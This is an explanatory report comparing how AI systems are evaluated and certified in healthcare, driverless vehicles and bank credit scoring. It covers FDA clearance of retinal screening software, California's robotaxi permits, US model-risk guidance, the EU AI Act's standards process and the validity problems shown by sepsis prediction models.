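# Standardised evaluation of AI for regulatory compliance and safety certification in healthcare, vehicles and finance

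## What is assessed and what certification means in each sector

Standardised evaluation of AI uses agreed methods to measure how a system behaves, so that people who did not run the tests can rely on the results. Regulators in healthcare, road transport and finance draw on these measurements to very different degrees when deciding whether a company may sell or use a system. Each sector inherited its procedures from products that did not learn from data, and the procedures have little in common. A good test result can lead to a government decision in one sector and to a memo in a company's files in another. Software that reads retinal photographs, a driverless taxi and a model that scores loan applicants illustrate these differences.

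### Three cases

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment prevents much of the blindness it causes. IDx-DR is software that looks for this damage. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports that the patient has more than mild disease, that they do not, or that the images are too poor to use. No doctor needs to interpret the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made its decision on 11 April 2018, three months after the company applied and before any sale in the United States. It gave the software a De Novo classification, which is used for new types of device, according to the agency's decision summary as reproduced in *IDx-DR* by Innolitics,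 a company that republishes FDA records. The classification let the company sell the software for one stated purpose and created a legal category, with its own conditions, for later products of the same type.

The assessment of a driverless taxi in California is broader. It covers the automated driving system (the hardware and software that do the whole driving task), the vehicle, and the company that runs the fleet. The federal regulator approves none of these in advance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) assesses the vehicle and its technology, the California Public Utilities Commission assesses the passenger service, and an operator needs permits from both (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*). The two approvals can come months apart. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo, Alphabet's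 robotaxi company, may operate, but CBS News reported at the time that Waymo still needed the commission's approval to offer paid rides in San Diego. The commission gave its approval in August 2026, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary passenger vehicle must have driven at least 50,000 test miles on public roads in autonomous mode. The maker also submits data on collisions, braking events and immobilised vehicles, and describes its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV may consult outside experts on the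 safety case, and it issues a Deployment Permit if it is satisfied.

A loan-scoring model estimates an applicant's chance of default from facts such as income and payment history. No US agency approves it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on such models with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition covers credit scores but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The bank arranges its own validation, and the resulting documents belong to the bank. The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than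 $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

### The terms

Evaluation is the broadest term and means measuring how a system behaves on defined tasks or in defined conditions, whatever the purpose. Validation is narrower and means showing with evidence that a system performs acceptably for its intended use. For example, an earlier laboratory evaluation of a system almost identical to the retinal software found that it detected 97% of cases, but in the primary care trial the figure was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a fall. In the laboratory evaluation, the experts and the software graded the same images, but in the trial the experts had better images than the software, which used photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training. The trial also recruited patients in a way that reduced selection bias. A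 regulator with only the laboratory figure would have known rather little about how the software performs in a clinic.

Verification checks whether developers built the system to its specification. The makers of IDx-DR tested single software units, then the units in combination, then the whole system, each against written pass and fail criteria. A system can pass all these checks and still be of no use to patients if the specification was wrong. Still, once a clinical trial exists, verification can be a large part of the evidence for clearing a later version. One later version of IDx-DR obtained clearance in June 2021 without new clinical data, according to the record at Innolitics; the company submitted software verification, validation and usability tests and cited the 2018 trial. Banks use "validation" to mean their own review of a model, which covers whether its concept is sound and how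 its estimates compare with what later happened.

Assessment and certification both depend on a system's intended use, meaning its stated purpose, users and setting. IDx-DR is intended to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it, using images from one camera, the Topcon NW400. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. This does not count as an error because glaucoma is outside the intended use. The FDA addressed this danger with a label warning that the device does not screen for glaucoma.

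A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or methods. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA encourages makers to consider the consensus standards it recognises, and a maker may submit a declaration of conformity to one. In the European Union, a harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request, can go further by giving products that follow it a presumption of meeting the law. (In a medical trial, a "reference standard" means the expert diagnosis that researchers treat as the truth.) Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements.

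Certification, in the strict sense, is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. None of the three cases ends in a certificate in this sense. The FDA gave permission to sell, the DMV gives permission to operate, and the bank files a report. In American vehicle law, however, "certify" usually means that the manufacturer vouches for its own compliance. California's DMV uses the word this way when it has a manufacturer certify its own test mileage.

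### Sensitivity, specificity and the operational design domain

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. In the retinal trial, 198 people had more than mild disease and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the other 621 people, a specificity of 90%. The pass marks, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The sensitivity estimate was above its pass mark, but its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below it.

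Low sensitivity leaves more people with untreated disease, and low specificity sends more healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged patient is ill, which also depends on how common the disease is. Here the software flagged 238 people, of whom 65 did not have the condition, and the researchers had deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find more disease. Among healthier patients, a larger share of those flagged would be false alarms, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Lenders face the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. If a lender lowers the estimated risk at which it refuses applicants, it avoids more defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid.

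Driving has no obvious list of cases and non-cases, so regulators begin with the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. These conditions, which include roads, weather and speeds, are called the operational design domain. California requires the manufacturer to declare this domain and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it.

A permit can allow a driverless car to operate in fewer conditions than it was designed for. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but still allowed them on surface streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the DMV saw a recurring pattern. It found an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*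 defines as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the investigation is open. Waymo has said that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all its driverless miles and does not show whether the cars were safe around freeway construction.

### Four legal arrangements

The cases fall under different legal arrangements, and a fourth, type approval, governs vehicles in Europe and Japan.

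| Arrangement | Where it applies | Who decides | When | What document results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Medical devices, such as the retinal software | The regulator (in the United States, the FDA) | Before the product goes on sale | An authorisation for a stated intended use |
| Type approval | Vehicles in the European Union and Japan | A government approval authority | Before vehicles of that design go on sale | An approval of the design |
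| Self-certification | Vehicles in the United States | The manufacturer; the federal regulator checks afterwards | Before sale, with government tests and recalls later | The manufacturer's own certification label; some states add an operating permit |
| Supervision of the firm | Banks in the United States, including their loan-scoring models | The bank, under the eye of its supervisors | Before and during use, on the bank's own schedule | The bank's validation records; no certificate for the model |

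Europe and the United States differ most clearly on ordinary cars. In the EU, an authority verifies that a vehicle meets the applicable standards before anyone may market it, while an American manufacturer needs no such approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. Unlike the American system, the European one also lets a manufacturer use one approval in many markets because, according to a Council of the EU document, countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement recognise approvals under its common regulations. Japan also requires government approval, and Ahsan and colleagues describe its practice for automated driving as specific to each operational design domain. To obtain approval in 2021 for a car that could drive itself in limited conditions, Honda had to supply a hazard analysis, a safety case and hardware validation.

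The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, sets safety standards but does not certify vehicles. Its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) says that manufacturers must exercise "reasonable care" when they certify compliance, and that a violation can cost up to $27,168. NHTSA's compliance testing programme, which the agency dates to 1968, checks vehicles after manufacturers have certified them. States decide who may operate driverless vehicles, and their rules differ. Of the ten jurisdictions that Ahsan and colleagues reviewed, four (California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia) require a permit. Georgia and North Carolina ask for little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law, so whether the same taxi with the same software needs a safety case depends on the state.

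### Product, process and organisation

An assessor can examine the product, the process that built it, or the organisation behind both. The retinal trial examined a product. The company froze the software before the study began, and the results describe that version. The FDA also examined the process, reviewing the hazard analysis, the tracing of requirements through the design, the list of unresolved faults, and a protocol for deciding which later changes would need a new submission.

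Assessment of automated driving now centres on the organisation. A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what manufacturers must do. The organisational requirement is an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. The process requirement is that test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also demonstrate that the driving system itself poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. California asks for similar things under separate headings of the safety case. US bank guidance focuses most heavily on process and organisation, covering governance, roles and controls, and sets no minimum accuracy for models.

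An audit of the organisation has one clear advantage over a product test, which is that its findings can remain relevant after the software changes, but it does not measure how the product behaves. Waymo's cars repeated a fault that the company had a process for reporting and correcting. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, filed a federal recall report in June on more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed service. In November its cars drove into another closed work zone.

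### A common test or a case-by-case argument

In all three sectors, regulators must determine when a common, validated test is enough for a legal decision and when they need an argument made for the particular system. For ordinary cars, US law relies on common tests, and each federal safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. Self-certification would hardly work otherwise, because the manufacturer must be able to run a test before the sale, and the agency must be able to repeat it afterwards and get the same result. Ahsan and colleagues point out that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless vehicles and that the country has no unified certification test for them. California's 50,000-mile driving minimum does not fill this gap because it sets no crash rate, so the safety case must supply the remaining evidence.

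The retinal software comes closest to being approved on test results alone. Doctors already had an accepted scale for the severity of the disease, the software gives one answer per patient, and a few hundred patients can reasonably represent the people who will use it. For later products of this type, the FDA kept the method of the software's trial but not its pass marks. Makers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but the FDA's conditions set no minimum for either.

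A bank can test a loan-scoring model by counting defaults, but only among the people it lent to, because it never learns how the applicants it refused would have behaved. US regulators also object to any common test because a practice that works at one bank may be inappropriate at another that has a different risk profile or uses the same model for a different purpose. They leave each bank to decide how much error it can accept.

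## How laws and technical standards turn test results into legal compliance

A test result counts towards legal compliance only when it is tied to a legal requirement. The European Union makes this link mainly through technical standards. Its AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024, sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Private standards organisations write the detailed methods, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, but the arrangement is far from complete for AI. The first approved standard, which gained legal effect in October 2026, covers how a company manages quality and does not specify how accurate its system should be.

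### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

The requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks, reducing them and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness (the ability to cope with errors and faults) and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies numerical thresholds or particular tests.

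In May 2023 the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, to write standards that fill in the detail of the EU's AI Act. It revised the request once the Act was final. The revised request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, data sets, accuracy, robustness and quality management. It asks for testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria where these apply. Every standard must also include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover.

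Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission then reviews each finished standard. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it said its checklist includes whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Until then, the standard has no legal effect under the Act.

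Once the standard is published, Article 40 presumes that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This mainly saves the provider from having to show that its methods are good enough, which it must do if it uses its own methods instead. The presumption applies only to the requirements listed in Annex Z. Authorities can still act against a system that breaks the rules, and a national government or the European Parliament can formally object to the standard.

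The provider next carries out the conformity assessment that Article 43 prescribes for its type of system. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the system complies, and applies the CE mark itself. For many systems, nobody outside the company has examined the evidence, although buyers sometimes mistake the mark for government approval.

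### Where the three cases fall

The Act lists loan scoring in Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Article 43 prescribes internal control for this use, which means the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed and monitors the system as the documents describe. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can need an outside assessor.

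A European bank that builds its own scoring model is therefore both provider and assessor. An American bank also validates its own model and keeps the file, but the European bank must meet binding requirements and sign a declaration, and it risks a fine. Under the Act, a bank that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial law has met most of its duty to run a quality management system. It must still manage risk, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

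The Act covers AI in medical devices by reference to the EU's medical device regulations, which are listed in Section A of Annex I. The AI is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and device law requires a third party to assess the device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow category of devices that makers may certify themselves can avoid this classification. Software that helps diagnose disease, such as the retinal software, normally needs assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The notified body checks whether the software meets the Act's AI requirements as part of the device assessment, provided it has shown the necessary competence.

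Vehicles are in Section B of the same annex, which lists products that the Act's requirements do not apply to directly. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law, a duty that has applied since 27 July 2026. A driverless taxi therefore needs type approval, which draws on UN vehicle rules, and its maker signs no declaration under the AI Act. Legislators expect vehicle law to include equivalent requirements "in due course" but have set no deadline.

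| Case | Place in the AI Act | Who assesses the system | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-scoring model | Annex III | The provider, through internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Retinal software | Annex I, Section A | A notified body, under device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Automated driving system | Annex I, Section B | A type-approval authority, under vehicle law | Not directly |

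### The 2026 amendments

The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The requirements would otherwise have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Legislators said they delayed the requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

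The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. Companies can now plan around a known date, but the standards may not be ready by then.

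A system that a provider lawfully put on the market or into service before its compliance date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. A lender that introduced a scoring model in November 2027 could keep using it for years without a conformity assessment under the Act. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

The device industry hoped for more than a delay. Its trade association, MedTech Europe, argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a maker of software that finds cancer in tissue samples must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety under device law, and that a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without protecting patients any better. Parliament was persuaded and voted on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported.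 The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements and prevailed, so only machinery moved to Section B.

The industry's objection is partly sound. Device makers will have to satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements, although Article 43 already combines the assessments into one procedure. The amending regulation's stated reason for the overlap is that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. It also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit an AI Act duty because product law already gives equal or better protection.

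A separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, could still move devices from Section A to Section B. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes this move as part of the package. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that device law would then take precedence and absorb the AI requirements. By 5 June 2026 the Council had not agreed its position and needed to do more work on the text, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Devices stay in Section A unless the reform becomes law.

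### Which standards exist

EN 18286:2026 was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to have such a system. The Commission published the reference to the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

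In mid-October 2026, therefore, no standard on risk management, accuracy, robustness, bias or data gave a presumption of conformity. Providers had an approved way to show that they had testing procedures, but no approved way to carry out the tests. The gap is wider for loan scoring, because banks can meet much of Article 17 through financial law and so gain less from EN 18286 than other providers.

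The missing standards are well behind schedule. The Commission's revised request of June 2025 gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August, about ten weeks, to deliver all of them, and they missed the deadline. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. The boards asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

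Even a standard finished on that schedule would gain legal effect only once its reference appeared in the Official Journal. For EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC had published by 30 July 2026, that took at least eleven more weeks. At the same pace, a standard published at the end of December 2026 would gain legal effect in mid-March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk requirements apply. Providers would have to choose metrics, collect data, run tests and write up the results in those eight months.

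The accuracy and risk standards may also need more correction than EN 18286 did. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. Guidance would help providers understand the law, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

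The 2026 amendments oblige the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, so that a manufacturer can test and document a device once for both. Device makers will have to wait longer for these joint standards, which are to build on the AI standards that the committee has yet to finish.

### How accurate is accurate enough

A finished accuracy standard may still leave the hardest decision, how accurate a system must be, to the provider. The Commission's request calls for standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels. A provider could do all of this well and still sell a system that makes too many mistakes.

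A poorly chosen metric can make a useless model look accurate. If 5 in every 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 95% of the time but catches no defaulters. The Commission's request helps prevent this problem by defining accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task and treating the percentage of correct answers as only one possible measure. A good standard would encourage the lender to use a measure that reveals the failure, such as the share of defaulters that the model catches.

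The lender would then have to decide what share is enough. Two lenders could follow the same standard, test on fresh data and report their uncertainty properly, yet one might find that its model catches 60% of defaulters and the other 80%. If the standard sets no minimum, both can declare their results and claim the presumption. Similarly, a provider might find that its model wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants in one group and 15% in another. A standard for bias can set out how to measure and record the gap, but whether five percentage points is acceptable depends on discrimination law and on a view of what is fair.

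Leaving the number out makes sense because the same standards have to cover exam scoring, recruitment, lending and surgical robots, and the harm from an error differs enormously between them. A single minimum would be too low for surgery or too high for almost everything else. The Commission acknowledges in its request that the standards cannot always consider every intended purpose, but it invites CEN and CENELEC to define metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified", so a later standard could set a minimum for credit scoring.

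The lack of a required performance level matters more when providers assess their own systems. A notified body can ask the maker of the retinal software why 87% sensitivity is appropriate and refuse a certificate if the answer is poor. With loan scoring, the provider chooses the metric, sets the level, runs the test and judges the result. A public authority may review the file later, perhaps after applicants have complained.

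The FDA gives standards a smaller role than the EU does. It does not commission them by law, as the European Commission does, and a maker's declaration of conformity to a recognised standard counts as evidence only on the points the standard covers. For a new type of device such as the retinal software, FDA staff still examine the rest of the submission and decide whether the product may go on sale. A recognised standard therefore shortens the FDA's review, whereas under the EU's internal control procedure no official reviews the file before release. The retinal researchers also discussed their trial's pass marks with the FDA, and a European lender has no equivalent discussions.

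### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Companies that cannot wait for the European standards can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An auditor examines how the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and handles risks across its AI work, so a certified company could still sell an inaccurate loan-scoring model.

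An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not even show that an organisation meets the AI Act's own management requirements, set out in Article 17. The Commission compared the standard with that article and found it unsuitable because the two have fundamentally different purposes and definitions of risk. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include lost revenue or a damaged reputation. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and the relevant harms are to health, safety and fundamental rights. A credit-scoring model that rejects reliable applicants from a small minority might pose little risk to the lender's business but could seriously harm those applicants.

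A comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, finds more specific gaps in ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 requires a strategy for conformity assessment, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities, and BSI lists nothing in the standard that corresponds to any of them. The Act also requires design, verification and validation procedures for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers company-level processes and lets the organisation choose which controls to apply. BSI sells training and certification, so it gains when companies believe they need another standard, but its reading agrees with the Commission's.

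EN 18286 closes these gaps for Article 17 but shares the more basic limitation. Before the standard was adopted, Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that following it would give a presumption of conformity with that article. A provider would still need separate evidence that its system satisfies the articles on risk, data, accuracy and robustness. Either certificate can make that evidence more believable, because a company with orderly test procedures is less likely to lose or misreport its results.

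### Private bodies and public rights

A committee that decides how lenders should measure bias has some influence over who gets a loan. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that private organisations were making such decisions out of public view. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

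The group also said that large technology companies dominated the work, a claim that outsiders can hardly check. Under the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, participants who pass on information from a meeting may not name the other participants or their employers without consent. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission has no official figures either, but it pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, which the complainants wanted disclosed, and a head count does not measure who has the time to draft the text.

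The case for delegating the work is mainly practical, since legislators cannot write test procedures for machine learning and revise them every time the methods improve. The Commission argues that the task needs people with deep technical knowledge, many of whom work in industry, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also points to three safeguards: seven of its officials follow the committee's work without a vote, anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the Commission can refuse to reference an inadequate standard.

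Groups outside industry also take part in writing standards, with some funding from the EU. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and the trade union confederation receives €366,000. ANEC's experts helped write EN 18286 from the start, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC pressed for clear requirements to protect consumers. A small-business association chairs the working group responsible for the risk management standard. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

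The Commission argues that draft standards can stay secret because they are not yet law, so the court's ruling on disclosure does not cover them. It adds that publishing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. This argument is legally neat but less satisfying in practice, because experts settle the important choices, such as which measure of bias to use, before a standard becomes part of EU law and the public gains a right to see it.

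The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it, but she suggested several ways for it to encourage more openness. She publicised these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

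Published minutes would show who argued for a particular measure of bias and whom they worked for, but not who ought to decide how much bias is tolerable. If the committee writes a limit into the standard, private experts decide for everyone; otherwise, each lender decides for its own applicants. The EU's institutions could set the limit themselves, in legislation or common specifications, but have so far preferred to leave such details to the standards.

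## What makes an AI assessment method valid

A provider that must declare how accurate its system is needs a validated assessment method, meaning a test procedure that researchers have itself checked and found to measure the intended quality consistently enough for the decision at hand. A score alone does not show whether anyone has checked the method behind it. Researchers have scored one piece of hospital software on the same patients and obtained clearly different results by changing only the definition of the disease.

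### Measuring the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a well-known failure in health systems, where the cost of a patient's care is treated as a measure of how much care the patient needs. People who struggle to get care also spend less on it, so a sick person with poor access looks healthy. A model could predict spending perfectly and still be useless as a measure of need. The paper points out that construct validity is stronger for software that reads retinal photographs, because the disease it looks for has a clinical definition and signs that a photograph can show.

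Criterion validity is how well an assessment's results agree with the real outcome that matters. A loan-scoring model can closely match the defaults on record and still be badly wrong about the applicants the lender refused. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because they also leave out those applicants. The lender could learn more by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though this would cause some extra defaults. In road safety, the difficulty is that serious crashes are rare. Developers therefore also count events such as hard braking, and someone then has to show that fewer of those events means fewer crashes.

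External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places and times. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could exploit information specific to a hospital instead of signs of disease. The usual practice of randomly splitting one set of images into training and test sets can fail to reveal this fault, because the misleading cue appears in both.

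### The reference answer

Researchers compare a system's output with a reference answer, but for some conditions experts disagree on that answer. One is sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, so researchers who need labels for thousands of patients write a definition that a computer can apply to hospital records. American institutions use three such definitions for different purposes.

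Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, identified 5,832 cases. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for public health surveillance, identified 3,881. SEP-1, the basis of hospital quality reporting, identified 2,366. None of these counts is simply correct. Sepsis-3 defines infection broadly, while the surveillance definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment together with organ damage.

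### "Detects sepsis early enough to help"

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect.

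*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 27,697 University of Michigan patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who went on to have sepsis.

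Most of the gap arose because the two sides measured different things. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from a clinician's action, such as ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition had little clinical meaning. That seems fair, but a hospital that bought the model for early warning would have learned very little from Epic's figure.

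Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system trains on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. The new version is clearly better, but its score also depends heavily on how it is tested.

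| Choice in the test | Alternatives | AUROC of version 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | SEP-1; Sepsis-3; Adult Sepsis Event | 0.94; 0.89; 0.85 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Unit scored | Each hospital stay once; every prediction, over the next four hours (Michigan) | 0.82; 0.75 | Wong and colleagues |
| Time window, with every prediction scored | Next four hours; rest of the hospital stay (Michigan) | 0.75; 0.72 | Wong and colleagues |
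| Latest prediction that counts | Up to the onset of sepsis; up to the first lactate order | 0.89; 0.75 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Patient sample | All encounters; patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.89; 0.75 | Dutta and colleagues |

The definition of sepsis that gives the model its best result depends on the metric. AUROC is highest under SEP-1, at 0.94, but the share of alerts that are correct is highest under Sepsis-3 (11.4%, against 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the surveillance definition). A vendor could truthfully advertise the AUROC of 0.94 and omit the other figures.

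Whether an alert counts as a correct early warning depends on the time window used in the evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many evaluations score the model once per patient. That way, an alert on the first day can count as a success for sepsis that begins on the ninth. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the alert level so that a sepsis model's sensitivity was 60% when they scored each hospital stay once. When they scored every prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity fell to 25%, and staff would have had to check 69 alerts to find one that was right. Extending the window to the rest of the stay cut that number to eight, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72.

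The reference label also sets the time from which researchers measure how early a warning comes. Using Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found a median warning time of 3.4 hours before onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. If that gap held generally, more than half of the model's correct alerts would have come after these clinicians wanted to start treatment. Eight cases are too few to establish that it does, but they show that a warning time of 3.4 hours means little without knowing when clinicians would want to treat.

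The Sepsis-3 definition counts only patients who received both a culture test and antibiotics, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis doctors never treated. If a model raises an alert for one of these patients, the evaluation records a false alarm, even though these are the patients an alert could help most.

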